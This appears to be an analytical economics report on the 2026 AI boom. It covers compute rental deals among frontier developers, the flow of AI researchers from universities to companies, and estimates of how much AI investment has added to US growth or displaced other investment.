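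Companies usually classify computing costs by purpose. SpaceX's filing, for instance, lists cloud computing for research separately from cloud computing that supports its revenue. If developers hand more of their research to AI, the cost should appear as research spending. But the accounts may not show how much of that spending pays for AI agents, which one would need to know to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's whole business plan depends on using its models for research, so this figure is important.

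Developers also can't move all of their inference compute to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for some of Anthropic's customers, and this probably used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for these chips but may not control what they run.

### Deals and rents since May

Anthropic's largest new source of compute has been a competitor. In May 2026, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its own models, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The price was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Forlini reports that by October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. That averages up to $2.7 billion a month.

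Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. These chips are also equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, so it is unlikely to rent more if it has chips to spare. Colossus 1 and the chips in the Google deal together equal 40% of SpaceX's compute in mid-2026, although SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2.

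These deals increase Anthropic's share and reduce SpaceXAI's, but they don't take compute from anyone outside the five leading developers. To take compute from others, OpenAI and Anthropic have to win most of the new capacity or outbid smaller customers. Anthropic is also arranging data centres of its own through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion, before interest, over five-year leases.

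Rents for AI chips had been falling for years before 2026. An hour on an H100 cost about $3 in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024 under a one-year contract. In August 2025, it cost $1.30 under a three-year contract. Then demand for coding tools and AI agents rose sharply, and prices increased by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly three times what similar computing power cost under a three-year contract in August 2025. A large customer in a hurry may pay well above the market price, so other customers' rents have probably risen less.

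Epoch AI forecast that the two leaders would gain share in 2026, and this seems to be happening, though Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of the year. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* databases, last updated in November. In testimony that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total.

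But higher rental prices make spending a less reliable measure of compute. OpenAI's tripled budget would buy 4.3 times as much compute as in 2025 if the price per unit fell by 30%, but only 2.3 times as much if it rose by 30%. OpenAI mostly uses long contracts, which protect it from much of the increase. Anthropic is more exposed, since it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter.

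The world's AI compute may also be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed. In May, Epoch AI expected hyperscalers' capex to rise by about 70% in 2026, but the four largest spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. If world compute more than triples this year, OpenAI and Anthropic could quadruple theirs and still end 2026 with less than the 27% share in Epoch AI's illustration.

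## Where AI researchers are going, and what they leave behind

Frontier developers compete for researchers as well as chips, and companies were hiring AI researchers away from American universities long before the current boom. The most detailed evidence comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Earlier studies mostly relied on surveys or publications, so they tended to lose track of researchers who joined a company and stopped publishing.

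Akcigit and colleagues linked a database of scientific papers to confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the person published most often in AI or a closely related subject, such as computer vision or data science. Because many people can share a name, the team searched for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the author's institution, then checked which of them had worked there within two years of the paper's publication. They matched 63% of the author entries on papers and could then see each matched person's employers and quarterly pay.

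The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means nearly any employer other than a university, so it includes hospitals as well as companies like Google. The number of AI researchers at universities also grew, from about 3,800 around 2000 to about 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from about 3,500 to about 22,500.

Pay at the top diverged much more. The threshold for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million a year, while the same gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%. The true difference is probably larger, since the records leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares.

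About 2.2% of academic AI researchers left for industry in 2010, and 3.4% did in 2021. Those under 40 were six times as likely to leave as their older colleagues, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017, the increase among young researchers came entirely from moves to large incumbents, which the study defines as companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The share of young academics moving to incumbents each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to all other companies stayed at 2.6%.

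The age limit complicates this result. Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the increase may come from its entry into the incumbent category. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all too young to count.

To see how moving to industry changes researchers' work, the team compared those who left with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Three years later, relative to those who changed universities, the leavers published about 64% fewer papers a year, obtained 530% more patents and earned 63% more. Before moving, the leavers averaged about 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the estimates amount to roughly 1.3 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year.

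All of this evidence predates the current boom. The pay data end a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the estimates for papers and patents cover moves between 2004 and 2018. Google was publishing important AI research in those years, including the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A move to a frontier developer that keeps its methods secret probably harms open science more than those earlier moves did.

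### Hiring between companies

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, studied how AI staff moved between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI terms, so their data include many people who apply AI in ordinary businesses. The ten American companies most central to these flows in 2022 were JPMorgan Chase, Walmart, General Motors and seven technology companies.

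The study measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every company hires the same number of people and close to 1 if one company does nearly all the hiring. Across the three regions, the coefficient for AI hiring rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785 in 2022. The top tenth of hiring companies took 73% of AI hires, up from 56%. But other hiring was more concentrated than AI hiring. In the United States in 2022, the coefficient was 0.812 for AI hires and 0.872 for all other hires.

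Some of the increase may come from how the measure is calculated. It leaves out companies that hired nobody, and when AI jobs were rare, many of the remaining companies may have hired only one or two people each, which would make hiring look evenly spread.

Li and colleagues also found that companies with many past AI hires attract more than a proportional share of new ones, a pattern called cumulative advantage. They estimate that an American company with ten times as many past AI hires as another would attract about 11 times as many new ones. For other staff, it would attract about nine times as many.

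Even so, the leading companies changed often. On average, 73% of the American companies most central to AI hiring kept that status the next year, compared with 91% in other hiring. A newcomer could still break into the group. Anthropic, which was nearly two years old when the data ended, now recruits from Google.

### The moves of 2026

No comparable dataset covers 2026, so the recent evidence consists of named departures, rough counts and reported offers. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI. Google had brought him back less than two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). In the same week, John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

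Startups have trouble keeping people too, even when they have raised enough money for chips. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI.

Universities have lost people from many fields. ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) cites a rough count by The Atlantic of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. Anthropic has been hiring physicists, economists and philosophers, and OpenAI has recruited people who worked on black holes, string theory and pure mathematics. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that in July the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, minutes after receiving the Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Three prominent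 economists who study AI's effect on work also moved: Alexander Imas to Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek to Anthropic.

All four are on leave from their universities, so it is too early to call them permanent losses. But the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who went to Anthropic on leave from the University of Illinois, then decided to give up his university post, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said it would be hard to give up a company's resources and return to a few graduate students with very limited equipment, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

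Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. It is unclear whether these arrangements are still common, since professors interviewed by Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether companies had become less willing to share researchers with universities.

The largest reported offers are far above the range in the Census data. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier on Security, 2026). *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reports of Meta packages worth $200 million to $500 million. The first offer averages $62.5 million a year, more than twenty times the 2021 threshold for the top 1%, even after adjusting for inflation. These figures come from press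 reports about a few people and give little idea of what most researchers earn.

Such offers make more sense when compared with the cost of compute. Meta plans to spend at least $135 billion on capex in 2026, and $62.5 million is less than 0.05% of that. A researcher who made Meta's chips even 1% more productive could be worth many times the salary. The same improvement would be worth much less to a company with few chips, and almost nothing financially to a university. Capital and talent therefore tend to gather in the same places.

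Compute also attracts researchers. Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind for the data, compute and budget that her safety research needed, according to ifanr. Two professors have left Stanford's business school this year, and its dean worries that compute, data and upcoming share sales will draw faculty away, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

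### What universities lose

The moves involved too few people to have emptied American science. Around 2020, Akcigit and colleagues' data contained about 34,000 AI researchers, or 2.6% of the 1.3 million scientists in all fields. If universities had kept their 2001 share of AI researchers, they would have employed roughly 7,000 more, or about 0.5% of all the scientists in the data. The Atlantic's 80 professors would be less than 1% of the 12,000 academic AI researchers, even if all 80 had worked on AI.

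Headcounts understate the loss if the people who leave are unusually productive, and some evidence suggests they are. Sanders and Schneier cite a model by Jurowetzki and colleagues, based on nearly seven million papers. It estimates that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers are 100 times as likely to move to industry in the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. Because the two groups differ in both career stage and citations, the comparison doesn't show how much more likely highly cited researchers are to leave than average ones at the same stage.

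Teaching may suffer more than one would expect from the number of departures, because a professor who leaves at 35 would have trained students for another thirty years. New PhDs are also moving away from universities. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by ifanr, found that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share going into academia fell from 42% to 20%. Gonzalez describes a cycle in which academics spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. If he is right that most won't return, what they learn will stay in the companies.

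Departures from universities to companies could also hurt open AI models. Before Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford for Meta in July, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing, argues that such departures weaken Western open models in their competition with Chinese ones.

Professors who stay at universities may publish more, but they still can't train a frontier model, so keeping them wouldn't restore the universities' old position. Academic labs built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s and fewer than 10% in the 2020s, in large part because of the price of compute.

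The loss of independent experts is harder to measure. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group funded partly by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a large technology company, thinks even the possibility of a job can influence what academics study and recommend. But Anthropic and Google say their economists' research gives the public better data, and some of that data exists only inside the companies.

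In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead check the quality of research, make sure that others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This would probably cost less than training large models, but it requires people who understand the newest systems, and companies are hiring many of them.

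Universities are also recruiting. Harvard's science departments have opened at least five searches for faculty who will apply AI to their work, according to *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026). *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports a jump in demand for philosophers of AI. But Harvard is in a hiring freeze, and its dean of science pitched themed searches as the only way to add positions within a year. A department that wants to hire therefore has a reason to look for someone who uses AI, so other subjects may lose out even if nobody leaves for a company.

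Governments can pay to recruit researchers, but they can't match what the companies offer. Canada is bringing in 64 researchers, 48 of them from American institutions, with more than $364 million in public funding, according to Slashdot's *Canada Hires 48 Scholars Away From Top US Universities* (2026). Meta reportedly offered one person more than two thirds of that amount.

Other sciences can also lose researchers who stay with the same employer. Google has reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the past year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left, according to a Financial Times report cited by ifanr. Before he resigned, Google had moved Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to a team working on AI that writes code. Google says its science work has broadened rather than changed direction, but Jumper's reassignment fits the claim that developers put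 general capability first.

### What other companies may gain

The optimistic view is that AI staff learn at the companies that invest most and take that knowledge with them when they leave. Wang and colleagues tested this with job histories from about 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. They estimated how a company's output depends on its own capital and staff and on the AI investments of the companies it hires from. After accounting for the number of workers, productivity gains from other companies' AI investments were two to three times as large as those from traditional information technology.

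Companies benefited when they hired from businesses with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, but hiring from other businesses brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think that people in the first kind of business see a project through from the data to the customer, and so learn things they can use elsewhere.

This is good evidence that AI knowledge can spread through job changes, but it is weaker evidence about frontier researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that the increase in moves out of universities was to large, old companies, which are less likely to be flat. Some skills learned at a frontier developer, such as keeping a training run going on 100,000 chips, are also of little use to a hospital or a manufacturer.

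The best-known moves of 2026 were between frontier developers. When Shazeer goes from Google to OpenAI, his knowledge helps OpenAI catch up or pull ahead. Such moves make it harder for any developer to keep a lead, and customers may benefit from lower prices. But they don't give other industries people who know how to build and adapt AI. That would require many researchers to leave frontier developers for ordinary companies, most of which can't match the pay.

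The evidence so far is stronger for the loss to universities than for the gain to other industries. Researchers start publishing less soon after they move, while the spillovers depend on them moving again, which few top researchers seem to be doing. Neither study estimates the value of the products that researchers build in the meantime, so they don't show whether the economy as a whole is better or worse off.

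### Whether AI could end the shortage

If AI could do research by itself, companies would have less reason to hire scarce researchers away from universities. By OpenAI's own account, its median researcher was already using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents in mid-August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure adds up the time of agents working in parallel, so it doesn't mean that AI did three days of human work.

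People still choose the priorities and judge the results. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human help, and the success figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more compute, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

Help of this kind eases the shortage of people who can write code and run experiments, but it may worsen the shortage of those who know which experiments are worth running. Each of them can now direct more work, which makes them worth more to an employer. This would be consistent with companies bidding enormous sums for a few researchers while agents take over more of the routine work.

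Universities will find it harder to use agents in the same way. At $600 a day for 250 working days a year, computing costs $150,000 per researcher, or $1.5 million for a group of ten. A university would probably pay more, since $600 is OpenAI's own cost. It would also get older models. Frazier and Chandar (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the public ones.

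OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the number of human researchers would no longer limit how much AI research a developer could do, and compute would matter even more. Some professors might then return to teaching because companies had stopped bidding for them. Universities would still need chips and access to the best models to do frontier research.

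## Is the economy already growing at two speeds?

In the US national accounts, AI-related business investment is clearly growing fast while other business investment stagnates or shrinks. It is less clear that the economy as a whole is split this way, because consumer spending is much larger than investment and also grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026. Estimates of AI's share of recent American growth range from "basically zero" to 92%, mostly because economists count different things.

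### How 4% of the economy can supply most of its growth

A category of spending contributes to GDP growth roughly in proportion to its size and its own growth rate:

contribution = share of GDP × growth rate.

If computers and software make up 4% of GDP and spending on them grows by 30%, they add 1.2 percentage points to growth. The other 96% of the economy has to grow by 1.25% to add as much. American statistics usually show quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up that quarter's pace for a year. A three-month rush of orders can therefore look like a trend.

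A category's share of total growth can be misleading when the total is small. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, estimated AI's contribution to growth quarter by quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the results as 0.14 percentage points for the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 for the first quarter of 2026. The economy grew at rates of 0.2% and 2.1% in those quarters, so AI's share of growth fell from about 70% to 35% even though its contribution rose fivefold.

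### Subtracting the imports

GDP counts only what a country produces. Statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. If an American company spends $100 on a data centre that includes $60 of imported chips, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $60, and GDP rises by $40.

The chips haven't reduced American output, because statisticians subtract the $60 only to remove what they have already counted in the $100. Kommersant cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. This conclusion would follow only if the investment had added less to growth than the imports subtracted.

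Growth depends on how these amounts change from one year to the next. Suppose the company spent $80 on data centres last year, including $40 on imported chips, and spends $100 this year, including $60 on imported chips. Investment and imports both rise by $20, so data centres add $40 to output in both years and contribute nothing to growth. This is how AI investment could be enormous in 2025 and still add almost nothing to that year's growth. Gizmodo quotes Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, as saying that it added "basically zero".

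The correction is hard to make precisely. Some imported computers are laptops for consumers, so Soto and colleagues weight computer imports by the ratio of capital goods to capital and consumer goods combined. If a company pays 20% more for the same number of chips, its real imports haven't increased, and an economist who ignores the price change will subtract too much. Chips waiting in a warehouse count as imports but not yet as investment in computers, which makes AI's contribution look too small in one quarter and too large in a later one.

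Subtracting imports may also remove some American output. The price of an imported server includes Nvidia's large margin on chips it designs in the United States. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that official statistics understate American output if they don't fully record this income as exports of services.

### From 92% to zero

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of growth. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. The 92% figure comes from a post on X by the Harvard economist Jason Furman on September 27, 2025.

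Later accounts described Furman's category too narrowly. The headline on Lichtenberg's article attributes the growth to data centres, and the Richmond Fed attributes it to "AI investments", but the category also includes office computers, photocopiers, medical instruments and ordinary business software. Furman also didn't subtract imports, which had soared early in 2025, from the investment figure. Imports did reduce the GDP growth he compared it with, so the share came out especially high. The government has since revised growth for the half-year from about 1.6% to about 2%. With the investment figure unchanged, the 92% would now be about 72%.

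Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, subtracted technology imports from similar investment data. This reduced the investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20% of growth, though their rounded figures imply about 15%. The third-quarter contribution was about 5% of growth, while Gizmodo reports a St. Louis Fed estimate of 39% for AI-related investment in the same quarter.

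*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis from the bank ING, shows that technology's measured share of growth depends on how it is defined, even with the same data. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, technology accounted for 50% of growth under a broad definition, 44% when counting only computers and software, and 36% after subtracting net imports.

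| Estimate | Period | Net of imports? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Partly | 35% (0.73 of 2.1 points) |
| Knightley, broad definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
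| Knightley, narrow definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |

For 2025, estimates of AI's contribution to growth that subtract imports are much closer together than the headlines suggest. Goldman Sachs found no contribution, the analyst Joseph Politano found about 0.2 percentage points according to Particle News, and the Bank of Italy economists' quarterly figures average a little under 0.4. The contribution seems to have been larger in the first half of 2026.

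All these estimates measure spending on technology, which companies in any industry can do. The output of technology industries is at least as relevant to two-speed growth. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured this, using *value added*, an industry's sales less the goods and services it buys from others. Computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. This measure needs no separate import correction. It includes the sale of AI services as well as the construction of data centres, but also much technology unrelated to AI.

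### Business investment outside AI

In February 2026, Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics found that total U.S. business investment had risen by 2.6% in the last quarter of 2025 (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). Investment in computers and communications equipment rose by 61%, and investment in software and other intellectual property rose by 7.4%. Investment in other equipment fell by 17%, a decline Allen called "worryingly broad-based". These appear to be annual rates, in which case investment in other equipment fell by about 4.5% over the three months.

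That one quarter was worse than the longer trend. According to Knightley, business investment outside computers and software was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from late 2024 to early 2026, so it had apparently stopped falling by the second quarter of 2026. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

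*AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevão, 2026), an article in the IMF's magazine, calls this pattern a "two-speed expansion", in which AI-intensive sectors grow quickly while construction, manufacturing and industries sensitive to interest rates fall behind. It is a signed opinion piece by the chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, a separate organisation, though people sometimes cite it as an IMF finding. Its main figure is the 16.5% growth in investment in information-processing equipment and software in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

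The slow sectors also have problems of their own. Mortgage rates have risen by more than a percentage point in a year, Baker reports, and housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Factory building boomed after the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing and research. Knightley attributes part of the later decline in construction to the end of that programme, which would have had this effect even if no data centres had been built.

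Tariffs alone could make the economy grow at two speeds. The Trump administration has largely exempted AI-related equipment from its broad tariffs, according to Axios, so a manufacturer may pay a tariff on its machinery while a data centre operator pays none on its servers. Morgan Stanley's chief economist, Michael Gapen, told clients in October 2025 that companies had absorbed the initial costs of tariffs by accepting lower profits and cutting labour costs, which could explain weak hiring even if AI played no part.

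Interest rates, subsidies and tariffs can explain much of the weakness, though AI spending may have added to it by raising borrowing costs or attracting construction workers.

### Growth in 2026

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on November 25, puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter and well above the first estimate of 3.4%. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* (牛, 2026) reports that investment in business equipment grew at a rate of 21.8% and total business investment at 16.1%, while housing investment continued to fall. Consumer spending grew at 4.2%, and since it makes up about two thirds of GDP, it contributed about 2.8 points, more than half of all growth.

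AI probably contributed little directly to growth. Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and semiconductors offset roughly all the growth from investment in computers and software. But companies were rushing to import equipment before a tariff on polysilicon products took effect on December 4, according to Kommersant. Some of that equipment may still have been in warehouses. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which used the first estimate, found that growing inventories explained most of the improvement over the second quarter. If those inventories included many AI chips, Chinn's method understates AI's contribution.

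EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok's estimate is hard to reconcile with Chinn's result unless it leaves out most of the import correction or covers a different period.

These figures don't fit a simple picture of a booming AI sector in a stagnant economy, because consumers were also spending freely and the war with Iran had pushed up military spending. But consumer spending may depend on AI too. Baker calculates that total wages rose by only 0.6% over the past year after inflation, too little to support such growth in consumption, and thinks richer households are spending their gains from shares.

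Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumption to rising wealth. That would be about two thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth. If AI shares accounted for half of the rise in wealth, they added about a third of a point, as much as some estimates of AI investment's entire net contribution. The fall in AI shares this autumn could reverse this. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that real consumer spending stalled in October, though one month is weak evidence.

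### The countries that sell the chips

The imports that American accounts subtract are other countries' exports, above all those of Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are based. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios. Knightley puts imports of technology products at $60 billion a month, three times as much as two years earlier. American exports of such products have grown too, but only from $9 billion to $17 billion a month.

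Trade statistics make it hard to see how much each country gains. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the servers the United States imported in 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, where companies assemble parts made elsewhere. Suppose the $60 of equipment in the data centre arrives from Mexico and contains $50 of Taiwanese and Korean chips. American statistics record $60 of imports from Mexico, but Mexico's GDP rises by only $10. If the chip makers import nothing, the other $50 is added to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea. Including the $40 of American output, world GDP rises by $100. AI investment can therefore add almost nothing to American growth in a year when it adds a lot to the world's.

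The exporters also gain from higher prices. American prices for computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 18.5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CEPR (2026), and 13.1% in the third, according to Baker. When a Korean company charges more for the same memory chip, South Korea's real output doesn't rise, but its income does, because each chip it exports pays for more imports. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in another Federal Reserve note, find that investment booms driven by rapidly improving equipment usually raise US import prices and widen the country's external deficit.

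These gains could make Taiwan and South Korea more vulnerable than the United States to a slowdown in data centre spending. If American companies stop building, the United States also imports less, which softens the effect on its GDP. Taiwan and South Korea would lose chip exports, and the only similar offset would be that they need fewer imported materials and machines.

### What growth would have been without AI

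Subtracting AI's contribution from GDP growth shows how much the rest of the economy grew during the AI boom, but not how much the economy would have grown without the boom, because the electricians, money and power that went into data centres would have had other uses. Furman made this point about his own calculation. He expected that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the boom, and thought that "in very rough terms" growth in other sectors could have replaced about half of what AI investment added.

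In his data, AI-related investment accounted for about 1.5 points of the economy's 1.6% growth in the first half of 2025. Without the boom, growth would have been about 0.1% if nothing had replaced that investment, or about 0.9% if other sectors had replaced half of it. The Bank of Italy economists' correction for imports lowers the contribution of AI investment to about 0.45 points. On that estimate, growth without the boom would have been about 1.4% if other sectors had replaced half of the investment.

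Rising share prices point the other way, since people would have spent less without them. The people who build data centres would also have spent less. Chinn notes that the short-run effect depends on how much extra domestic spending each dollar of investment generates and how much each dollar of imports displaces. He thinks the imports displaced little, because American factories make few substitutes for Taiwanese chips.

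## Does AI investment displace other investment?

American investment outside AI has been weak throughout the AI boom. Tariffs, high interest rates and the end of factory subsidies would have weakened it even without AI, and economists disagree widely about how much AI has added. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI is crowding out investment in everything else. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that, by raising borrowing costs, AI has reduced other investment by about $10 billion, less than 2% of this year's American AI investment. Much of the disagreement arises because they have measured different things.

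### Who makes room for a data centre

A country's output (Y) consists of consumption (C), investment (I), government purchases (G) and exports (X), less imports (M). National saving (S) is the output that households and the government don't use up, or Y − C − G. Together these give

I = S + (M − X).

A country that imports more than it exports has to borrow the difference from foreigners or sell them assets. Leaving aside income from earlier investments, the trade deficit (M − X) therefore equals the net inflow of foreign money, and domestic investment equals domestic saving plus that inflow.

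Suppose a country produces $100, consumes $80 (including what the government uses) and imports $3 more than it exports. It saves $20 and invests $23. If its companies want to spend another $2 on data centres, that $2 has to be matched by higher saving, higher foreign inflows, lower investment elsewhere, or some combination of these. This accounting identity always holds, but it doesn't determine which of these happens.

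When many people are out of work, building a data centre can itself increase saving. The project employs electricians who had no job, they spend their wages, output grows, and people save part of the new income. Other companies may also invest more because their customers have more money, which economists call *crowding in*. Near full employment, output can't grow much faster, so whoever builds a data centre has to draw money and electricians away from other uses. Interest rates and wages then rise until households save more, foreigners send more money, or other investors give up their plans. The United States is now near full employment, and its inflation is above the Federal Reserve's 2% target.

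The money for the AI boom has had to come from higher American saving or lower investment in other things, because foreign inflows have not risen. Imported chips would reduce displacement if they widened the trade deficit, since foreigners would then in effect supply the money for them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra AI spending, so Americans would have had to fund only the other quarter if nothing else in their trade had changed. But the rest of the trade deficit shrank while AI imports surged, and the overall balance stayed about the same.

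Furman's figures suggest that roughly half of the rise in AI investment displaced other private investment and the rest added to the total. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, while all other private investment had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. That drop of 0.7 points, or about $230 billion a year, is a little over half of the rise in AI spending.

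The $230 billion is how much more other companies and home builders would be investing if they had kept their share of the economy. GDP grew by about 15% in dollars over the period, so investment outside AI still rose by roughly 10%, though inflation probably accounts for most of that increase. The figure includes the effects of tariffs and everything else that happened in those years, as well as any effect of AI investment.

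AI investment may soon take up a larger share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that investment in planned American data centres and their power supply would average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Furman puts current spending at about 2.5%.

### The argument that AI is to blame

*AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) compares business investment in information processing and software with all other investment, each as a share of GDP. Since the beginning of 2023, technology's share has risen while the share of other investment has fallen. Economists usually worry about crowding out when governments run deficits, but Krugman argues that a surge in private spending has the same effect. AI companies compete for the available saving, which raises interest rates and causes other borrowers to drop out.

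If AI drives up interest rates, the AI companies themselves are hardly affected, because chips lose value so fast. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly the interest on its price plus its loss of value. Suppose a chip loses 20% of its value in a year and a house loses 2%. When the interest rate rises from 6% to 7.3%, the yearly cost per dollar invested rises 5% for the chip, from 26 cents to 27.3 cents, and 16% for the house, from 8 cents to 9.3 cents. Higher rates therefore hurt home builders and landlords much more than data centre owners.

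Construction spending has moved as this argument predicts. Krugman's *Crowding Out America* (2026) reports that, after inflation, spending on housing construction has fallen by nearly 13% since October 2024 and on factory construction by nearly 40%, while spending on data centre construction has risen by 153%. Furman finds that office and warehouse construction each fell by 13% in the past year. Krugman concedes that changes in federal policy also hurt factory building.

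By contrast, investment outside technology rose during the technology boom of the 1990s. Krugman attributes this mostly to large inflows of foreign money to the United States, and he finds no sign of a similar surge now. Another difference is that the federal government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001, which added to national saving, while it now runs large deficits.

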